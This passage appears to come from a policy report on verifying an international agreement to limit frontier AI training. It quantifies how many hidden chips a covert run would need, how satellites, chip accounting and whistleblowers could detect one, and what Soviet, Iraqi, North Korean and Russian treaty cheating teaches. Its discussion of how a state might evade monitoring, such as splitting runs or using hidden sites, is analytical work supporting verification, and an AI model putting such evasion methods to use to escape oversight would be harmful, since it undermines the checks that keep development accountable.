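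Once the parties have decided how large a run would be significant, they can work out how many hidden chips would be needed for it. Let F be the size of that run in FLOP, s the speed of one chip, and T the time the other side needs to notice the run and stop it. The number of hidden chips that could just finish in time is

N = F / (sT).

The table assumes, as before, that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It allows 30 days to notice the run and 60 days to confirm the suspicion and force a halt. It also uses the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

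| Significant run at signing | Hidden H100s needed at signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 1,100 | 360 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 110,000 | 36,000 |

Nobody has established which row is right. A government that believes a modest improvement could be decisive would choose the top row, and its monitors would have to find a few hundred chips by the second year. The number of chips needed falls to a ninth in two years. Plutonium is much easier to monitor in this respect, because the amount needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. If the parties restricted research into new algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, the number of chips needed would fall more slowly.

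### How many months of warning?

Suppose both governments regard a run of 10^26 FLOP as significant, and one of them has 20,000 H100s in a secret building. The chips would take 145 days to complete a run of that size. If the other government takes 60 days to force a halt, it has to notice by day 85. To have a 90% chance of noticing by then, its monitors would need a 56% chance of spotting the project each month, assuming that chance is constant and independent from month to month.

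Monitors would have a much easier job if they could also find the building during construction. If construction took a year, they would have almost 15 months to notice it, and a 14% chance of detection each month would be enough. Carter's submarines gave American intelligence the same advantage. Monitors would lose much of it if a state had prepared its building before the agreement.

A year after signing, the cheater could reach the same capability with a third of the compute. The run would take only 48 days, so a government that needed 60 days to force a halt would have to find the chips before training began.

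Forcing a halt in the last week of a training run would achieve little, because developers save copies of the weights during training and the cheater would already have a nearly complete model. The early detection that Wasil and colleagues ask for would therefore have to come well before the end of the run.

Once a model exists, the other side can hardly eliminate it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A government could destroy the data center that produced it and still not know how many copies exist. Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles also applies poorly to AI models. A missile force needs flight tests, trained crews and bases, all visible from outside, whereas engineers can test a model in the building where they trained it, and its weights do not become less reliable in storage.

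Discovering the cheating after the model was trained would still have some value. Running the model at scale might take far more chips than the cheater has hidden. The other government could also try to catch up. With 200,000 H100s in its declared data centers, it could repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, plus preparation time. Late discovery might therefore be enough if a lead of a few months brought only a modest advantage. If such a lead were decisive, detecting the finished model would not help, and a government would need to detect the chips or the building.

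### False alarms

A government worried about late detection may want monitors to raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Milburn and Watman made a similar argument about SALT II. They argued that the United States needed only a feeling of uneasiness, not proof that would satisfy a court, to ask the Soviets about suspicious behavior. But the weaker the required evidence, the more often monitors will mistake honest behavior for cheating.

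Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings with enough power and cooling to hold a significant number of chips, and one of them houses a covert project. Monitors assess every building once a year, with the IAEA's higher detection probability (90%) and its usual maximum false-alarm rate (5%). On average they raise 0.9 alarms a year about the building with the project and 50 about the other 999. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.9 divided by 50.9, or about 2%.

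In general, let r be the share of buildings that hide a project, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm probability. The chance that an alarm is real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

With the same detector, this chance depends heavily on how common cheating is.

| Buildings hiding a project, out of 1,000 | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
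| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

An honest country would also set off about 50 alarms a year. That total would often vary by about seven by chance, so the other government could learn almost nothing from one extra alarm. If it could inspect only seven of the flagged buildings, the number of inspections Washington proposed in 1963, it would have about a 12% chance of both flagging the building where the cheating took place and visiting it. With three inspections, the number Khrushchev offered, the chance would be about 5%.

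Monitors can reduce false alarms by checking each suspicious building again with a different method, such as power records after satellite images. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, an average of 2.5 innocent buildings a year will fail both. A third such check reduces this to about one every eight years, and a building that fails all three is 85% likely to be guilty. But monitors now catch a guilty building only if it fails all three checks, so the probability of detection drops from 90% to 73%. The extra checks also take time, and in the example above the government had none to spare after the first year.

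A government can require more evidence for stronger responses. It could ask for an explanation after one alarm, demand a visit after two, and restart its own training runs only after three. Milburn and Watman recommended a similar range of responses, from consultation to a limited breach in return. This works best when early questions are easy to ask and the other side doesn't treat each one as an accusation or an attempt at espionage.

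The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) that American intelligence had underestimated how fast the Soviets were deploying some weapons and overestimated others, including in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The committee thought better satellites and analysis had reduced these errors since 1970, but still warned senators not to expect absolute certainty.

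False alarms do much more harm if a government treats one as a reason to leave. Suppose monitors give a single verdict on the whole country each year, with a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it has cheated. A government that withdrew after the first such finding would have a 40% chance of abandoning an honest partner within ten years. If both governments followed this rule, and their monitors made independent mistakes, the agreement would have a 64% chance of collapsing in that time without any cheating.

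## How much secret training could go unnoticed?

By the estimates above, a significant breach could take from 3,200 to 320,000 H100s when an agreement begins, and fewer each year after that. Monitors could catch it by finding the building that houses the chips, comparing chips produced with chips declared, or hearing about the project from someone who works on it. Almost all the published research relies on open sources, so intelligence agencies may be better at detecting breaches than it suggests.

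### Finding the building

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most sites of this size if nobody tries to hide them, because the cooling equipment reveals them. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or chiller plants that normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, so it is much harder to identify.

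The figure of ten megawatts is based on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, since a program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's better images, might reveal smaller facilities.

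Electricity records are less distinctive, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. The rival's utilities would also have to hand over the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, checking every site once a year would produce at most 66 false alarms in the first group but up to 1,500 in the second.

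All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. The table lists their judgments and how much training each site could do in a year at the chip speed assumed earlier.

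| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Chance of finding the site | Training in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | poor even if nobody hides it | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | good if nobody hides it, uncertain otherwise | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | good, though a determined state might still hide it | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A hidden site of 100,000 H100s would exceed even the most permissive of the proposed limits, 10^27 FLOP, in less than ten months.

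### Counting the chips

A state can only hide chips it has, so chip production limits how much compute could be secret. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a month.

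A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. An agreement that required owners to declare their chips would close much of this gap if the owners were honest.

The figures for China alone are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Chinese declarations of two million and four million would both fall within this range, so the United States could not tell from such an estimate that several hundred thousand chips were missing. Inspectors could narrow the range with records from chip factories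 and sellers, but Chinese companies would hold some of those records because they supply many of the country's chips.

China would have the same difficulty checking American declarations, and it would have more chips to count. If the United States holds several times as many chips as China, hiding the same percentage would give it several times as much secret compute. Published estimates of hidden compute mostly cover Chinese cheating, so they are little use to Beijing in judging the risk of American cheating.

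Some error would remain even at declared sites. Dean and Larsen argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that robust auditing of declared compute could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with ten million H100-equivalents, 6% would be 600,000, far more than the largest secret site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. But inspectors would at least know where those chips were.

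### What chip smuggling shows

The best real-world evidence of undeclared compute comes from chips smuggled into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time.

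Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounted claims that might be false, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, and gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both have wide ranges, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The main unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and a government would most want to know the same thing about cheating under a treaty.

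Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and one of them, Megaspeed, may be partly a false alarm. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, imported at least 136,000 of them from Nvidia. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. So even a manufacturer checking its own products at a cooperative customer had trouble establishing whether tens of thousands of chips were missing.

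In the other large case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers toward China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about that value of equipment. Grunewald points out that the equipment would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Monitors who compared chip deliveries with local electricity supply would have had good reason to ask questions.

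Public records show much less than this. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative organization C4ADS, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and China through other countries. At the price the universities paid, these would together amount to about 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

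The 660,000 smuggled chips are undeclared to Washington, but they shouldn't be counted as hidden, because their users have no need to conceal them inside China, where selling them is legal. Sellers there advertise openly enough for American reporters to interview them. Under a treaty, Beijing would have promised to register these chips, and inspectors could visit the data centers that house them. Smugglers also need secrecy only until a shipment arrives, whereas a covert project has to stay secret for months or years afterward.

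In other ways the danger may be greater than smuggling suggests. Smugglers are mostly private traders who have to find customers, while a government could use its intelligence services, pay whatever the chips cost and keep them without advertising. Chips already smuggled are also a problem for a future agreement, because the manufacturers' sales records no longer show where they are.

### How much could a state hold back?

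*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most explicit estimate for a treaty. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and under mutual inspection. The group estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal took effect without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the group puts the chance that the true figure is higher at about 10%. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

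Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives a simplified account of the method. Most chips sit in data centers so large that a state could hardly hide them. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers, and would locate about 98.5% of all chips. A cheater could be using at most the remaining share, roughly 1.5%.

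In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's central estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. With today's stock of roughly 20 million, the same percentages would give 20,000 to 280,000.

The smuggling figures provide a rough check on the estimate. If an agreement began today and China withheld all 660,000 smuggled chips, investigators would have to find more than half of them to bring the hidden share below 1.4%. By 2029, those chips would make up about 0.3% of the stock in the scenario. The estimate therefore looks optimistic for an agreement signed now, but it is plausible for 2029 if smuggling grows more slowly than chip production.

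The interval also depends on the requirement for "unambiguous evidence". Washington might have satellite images, gaps in sales records and a defector's story, and still lack proof. A government willing to act on suspicion could stop a smaller diversion than the interval implies, but it would also act on more false alarms. The forecasters themselves disagree about the estimate. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, says that "many on our team had different intuitions" about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

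### How fast would a hidden project advance?

Even a million hidden chips would be a small part of the world's compute. In one branch of the AI 2040 scenario, a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while companies elsewhere devote about 100 million to AI research and development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI 2040 group concluded that a project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

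The reasoning is that developers use compute to train models and also to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Larsen gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the project keeps the models it already has and continues to find some improvements. In the model behind this guess, the slowdown is a power of the cut. A project with 1/k of a competitor's compute takes longer by a factor of

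N = k^0.78,

where the exponent is the one that turns a tenfold cut into a sixfold slowdown. If a leading company had ten million H100-equivalents, the covert project with 500,000 would have a twentieth as much and would advance about ten times more slowly. The ends of Larsen's interval give a factor of 5 and a factor of 15. Progress that would take the company a year would take the covert project somewhere between five and fifteen years.

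A separate model supports the same conclusion. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI agents usually fail at it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that this time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If so, a project that could not add chips would make much less progress. But Whitfill and colleagues assume that software cannot improve itself explosively without more hardware, and this kind of improvement is what most worries people about small secret projects.

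Whether that can happen depends partly on how researchers discover better algorithms. Epoch AI asks whether the most important improvements work on small models as well as large ones. If their benefits appear only at large scale, a project with few chips would struggle to find them. The main weakness in the case for slow progress is that a covert project could still copy these improvements, by reading what other researchers publish or stealing what they don't. A state that stole the weights of a leading model would start from the frontier without doing any training. It could also train its own system on a better model's answers (distillation). Larsen lists weight theft and distillation among the questions the group has not settled.

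The number of chips a covert project needs also depends on when the agreement begins. If AI can already do most AI research by then, the project starts with automated researchers and needs fewer chips to make a given advance than it would with ordinary models and human researchers. A project with 100,000 hidden chips may gain little advantage while everyone else's AI is also improving, but under a complete halt even slow progress would eventually carry it past them.

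### A shrinking target

If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a significant run, N at signing, by a factor of a each year, that number drops to the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find after

t = ln(N / 10,000) / ln a

years. The table applies this to runs of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, which needed 32,000 and 320,000 hidden H100s at signing in the earlier example. The middle column uses the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite. The other two show a slower fall, which restrictions on research might achieve, and a much faster one.

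| Size of a significant run at signing | 1.5-fold fall each year | Threefold fall | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |

After that point, satellites may well miss the sites monitors are looking for, even if nobody hides them. Better hardware would bring that point sooner. Satellites detect the cooling for ten megawatts of heat, so if new chips did twice as much work for the same power, a ten-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten expects that dangerous AI will eventually need only the kind of hardware that a university owns, and that distrustful states will then be unable to verify any agreement. The plan in AI 2040 is meant to be finished before this happens.

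These times assume that the cheater has only as many chips as it needs. If a state had hidden 100,000 chips at signing and training efficiency tripled each year, three years later those chips could do as much training as 2.7 million could have done at signing. The threat from the site would therefore keep growing if monitors failed to find it in the first year.

A state might also divide one training run among many small sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids this, but a ban is of little use if nobody can detect violations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated such training at untried scales by extrapolating from published experiments. The results suggested that the draft's definition of a cluster left such training feasible. MIRI has since tightened the definition, and says the change nearly doubles the cost of such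 an operation and forces a cheater to use five times as many sites.

The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that a state could keep this secret. Dividing the run makes each building harder to spot from above, but more people could reveal the operation, and finding one site might lead inspectors to others. This conclusion depends on the size of the forbidden run, and improvements in algorithms would reduce the number of sites roughly in proportion.

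### People who know

Human sources can reveal things that satellites cannot, such as what the chips in a building are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper classes satellite images as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on finding unknown buildings, so they give satellites a larger role. They expect human sources to be less useful for smaller sites, which employ fewer people.

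How much whistleblowers would help depends on how many people know about the project and how likely each of them is to report it. If n people know and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
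| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | almost certain |

Nobody knows how likely each person in a secret AI project is to reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A government can lower the likelihood for everyone at once by choosing staff it trusts and threatening those who might talk. Rewards and offers of asylum might raise it.

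Even if a report within a year is fairly likely, it may come too late. With 500 people and a p of 0.1%, the chance of a report is about 4% a month. In the earlier example, monitors had 15 months to notice 20,000 hidden chips and needed a 14% chance of detection each month to have a 90% chance overall. Whistleblowers alone would give them about a 46% chance over that period, so they would need satellites or other methods to reach 90%.

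Human sources have the practical advantage of needing little new technology. Baker and colleagues think that states could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with relatively little preparation, whereas devices that monitor chips still need a great deal of research. Interviews work only if the staff cannot lie convincingly. AI Futures Project expects better lie detectors to make signatories very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. It is less sure of detection without them, but still thinks that somebody would very likely have discovered a project of 500,000 chips by then. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse lie detectors.

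Human and physical evidence are most useful together. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 suspicious buildings held a covert project, an alarm had only a 2% chance of being real. If an informant correctly narrowed the search to ten buildings, an alarm from the same detector would have a 67% chance of being real. Inspectors could then visit a few sites instead of dozens.

An informant's report is harder to use in a dispute. Baker and colleagues note that other countries cannot easily check a national intelligence agency's claims. A government that learns of a hidden site from an informant may have to either expose the informant or demand an inspection without explaining why.

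## What does the record of past arms agreements show about cheating?

Several states have secretly broken arms agreements. Other governments noticed some of these breaches within a few years and missed others for a decade or more. None of these breaches involved a technology quite like AI, but they are the best evidence of how a government hides a forbidden program and how it gets discovered.

### Two programs that monitors missed

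The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons, but it has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons program in the world. Alibek's *Biohazard*, a memoir by one of the program's deputy directors, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan that received help from the ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences. Many of the laboratories posed as a commercial organization called Biopreparat, which employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to Wright's *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001).

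Western governments had some warning in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. But they had little idea of the program's size until October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the program he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The Soviet collapse probably did more to shrink the program than any penalty, since more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991. The program did not visibly change the balance of power, because both superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, but in a war Western countries would have faced a threat they had badly underestimated.

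Pasechnik's defection gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders talk. If 3,000 people knew about the program for 14 years and one of them revealed it, the chance that a given person would do so in a given year was about 0.002%, below the lowest value considered earlier for a covert AI project, 0.01%. At the Soviet rate, a project with 500 staff would have only about a 1% chance of exposure by an insider each year. A single defection is weak evidence, and Soviet scientists had few chances to travel abroad. Some of the 3,000 may also not have known what their work was for, which would make the true rate higher. Still, counting on a quick report from an insider would be unwise.

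Iraq hid its nuclear program from inspectors who were already in the country. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that between 1981 and 1991 it spent $5–10 billion on a secret effort that employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judge that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, so they missed even the work done in buildings next to those they visited.

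Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the program. The ceasefire terms of 1991 gave inspectors far wider access, and they found plants that Iraq had left out of its declarations. The IAEA then destroyed or removed the program's buildings and equipment, as FAS records. Iraq never got a bomb, so the balance of power did not change, but this owed more to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed than to verification. (By 2003 American intelligence had made the opposite mistake and believed in Iraqi weapons programs that no longer existed.)

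### Three violations that monitors found

North Korea was also a party to the NPT, and in May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990, far less than a bomb needs. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it, and the two did not match. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. American satellites had photographed two structures that looked like waste stores, and according to a United Nations account, North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Hans Blix, the director general of the IAEA, noted that one of the sites had been covered with earth and landscaped only that fall.

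Inspectors had therefore found the discrepancy within months of arriving, two or three years after the plutonium work. This did not help them much, because North Korea called the buildings military installations and refused to let them in, even after the IAEA's board formally backed Blix's demand in February 1993. The hidden plutonium may have been enough for one or two weapons. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Of the five cases, this is the only one in which the cheater went on to change the balance of power, and also the one in which inspectors discovered the deception fastest.

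The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. It required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors across its interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The newspaper's *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that the radar consisted of two ten-story buildings, yet an American satellite first detected it in July 1983, after several years of construction.

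Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that it was poorly placed for this and ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. Soviet officials acknowledged the violation in an internal note in December 1986. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted it publicly only in October 1989, in a speech covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, and the Soviets later dismantled the site. The radar never went into operation. Even if it had, it could not have protected the country from an American attack without a large force of interceptors, which monitors could also have seen.

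The INF Treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including Russia's 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 briefing, explains how Russia disguised the missile. The treaty let a state test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 this way, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometers. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. An AI developer could try something similar under a compute limit by presenting one large training run as several small ones.

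Coats dates the start of the missile's development to the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites press reports that American officials had concerns by 2008. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the allegations, and acknowledged the missile's existence only after Washington published its Russian name in 2017. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

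In early 2017 James Mattis, then the nominee for Secretary of Defense, said that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage." Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister had confirmed the missile's use against Ukraine, and reported 23 launches since August of that year. Two experts later examined photographs of debris and found strong signs that Russia had used the missile, according to The Jerusalem Post. A breach that seems minor when monitors find it may matter more once the treaty has collapsed and the cheater can build openly.

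In these three cases, governments took longer to settle a problem than monitors took to notice it. Five years passed between the first American concerns about the 9M729 and the first complaint to Moscow, and six between the first satellite image of Krasnoyarsk and the Soviet admission. The earlier estimates of significant hidden compute are based on a training run being noticed and stopped within 90 days. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, a cheater would need 32,000 H100s. With five years, it would need about 1,600. Governments might act faster against a secret AI project than the United States did over the 9M729, a missile that brought little advantage, but to meet the 90-day limit they would have to act about twenty times faster.

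### A good record, but few attempts

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds the overall record of nuclear verification fairly encouraging. There are three main kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop new states from getting the bomb, those that limit American and Russian weapons, and those that ban tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure.

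| Purpose of the agreements | Strongest system | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new states from getting the bomb | IAEA inspections under an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors investigate undeclared sites | detected undeclared nuclear activity in Iran |
| Limit American and Russian weapons | inspections and satellites under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | detected the 9M729 |
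| Ban nuclear tests | a network of about 300 sensor stations | detected all six known North Korean tests |

Weaker verification systems did worse. Where no Additional Protocol was in force, IAEA safeguards did not detect the secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria were building. They also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. However, Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared plant. This fits the expectation that a state cheating on an AI capability agreement would prefer to do so in a hidden building rather than a monitored data center.

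The public would not know about a violation that no government discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few such violations in the nuclear case. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is much weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model to find flaws in its rival's computer networks, or to design better weapons, without admitting that the model existed. The first reason also did not hold for the Soviet biological program, which Moscow kept secret even though this meant it could not deter anyone.

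There have also been very few attempts to cheat. Russia's 9M729 missile is the only secret and serious violation that either government has alleged under the three American–Russian treaties in the table, and Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol. A system that missed half of all serious violations would still have a 50% chance of catching the first one. North Korea announced its tests and had not signed the test ban, so detecting them is weak evidence that the sensors would catch a state that tried to muffle an explosion. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, before Russia developed the 9M729, so it was American intelligence that found the missile, not the treaty's inspectors.

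The small number of attempts to cheat would be encouraging if states held back because they expected to be caught. But it could also mean that most states never wanted to cheat, or that those that did stayed out of the agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. States can also refuse an Additional Protocol, and Iran stopped applying the one it had. An agreement on frontier AI could not leave out China or the United States, even if one of them were the most reluctant country. Either might sign under pressure while intending to cheat, and nuclear inspectors have little experience with such signatories.

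A more important limit of Baker's finding for a first AI agreement is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, expanded to all declared nuclear facilities, and gained its powers to look for undeclared ones only after it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. If AI verification develops in the same way, the weaker systems' poor record is the better guide to its early years. Other states had time to learn from Iraq because it had not yet built a bomb. They might not get that chance if the first undetected AI project gave its owner a decisive lead.

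### What gave the cheaters away

The size of a program was a poor guide to how hard it was to hide. The Soviet and Iraqi programs each employed thousands of people and were not properly detected for ten years or more, while a satellite found the two buildings at Krasnoyarsk before they were finished. Cheating was easier to detect when it looked different from permitted activity from the outside.

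| Case | Resemblance to permitted activity | Access for inspectors | Main source of exposure | Time before strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | close, since laboratories posed as civilian ones | none | a defector | 14 years |
| Iraq's nuclear program | moderate, with some work beside declared sites | declared sites only | defeat in war | about 10 years |
| North Korea's plutonium | moderate, with waste sites disguised | declared sites, but not the two suspected ones | samples and satellite images | 2–3 years |
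| Krasnoyarsk radar | slight, since its location and direction gave it away | none when discovered | satellite images | several years |
| 9M729 missile | close, since it resembled legal missiles | none after 2001 | American intelligence | at least 3 years |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers a more general explanation. They classify technologies by how easily observers can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. The harder it is to tell a weapon from civilian technology, the more monitoring other states need to detect a violation. Integration is also a problem because inspectors looking for the weapon will see much that is unrelated to it.

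Inspectors helped only where they could go to the right place or measure something that carried traces of activity elsewhere. Inspectors in Iraq could do neither. In North Korea, samples from a declared laboratory revealed work the government had concealed, although inspectors never saw inside the suspected waste stores and relied on American satellites to know where to look. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies were the main reason the IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. When the original safeguards were negotiated, governments expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, but in Iraq the agencies failed to do so. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the same agencies, which belong to the parties that distrust each other.

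### Between missiles and biology

Daley places frontier compute uneasily between missiles and biology. Like a missile base, a large training cluster is a physical installation that satellites can find. It also needs thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of companies. Even nuclear inspectors lack this advantage because, as Baker notes, uranium and the equipment for processing it come from many more places. Biological inspectors would have an even harder job, because microbes multiply and ordinary companies use the equipment for growing them.

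Once inspectors are inside a building, AI looks more like biology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a computing cluster can serve customers, run permitted experiments or train a forbidden model. AI development also leaves fewer of the traces that helped expose other programs, since a model needs no flight tests and training leaves no particles that inspectors could collect years later. Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the environmental samples that nuclear inspectors use, and suggests chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity. Such a log could show what a declared chip had done but would not reveal undeclared chips.

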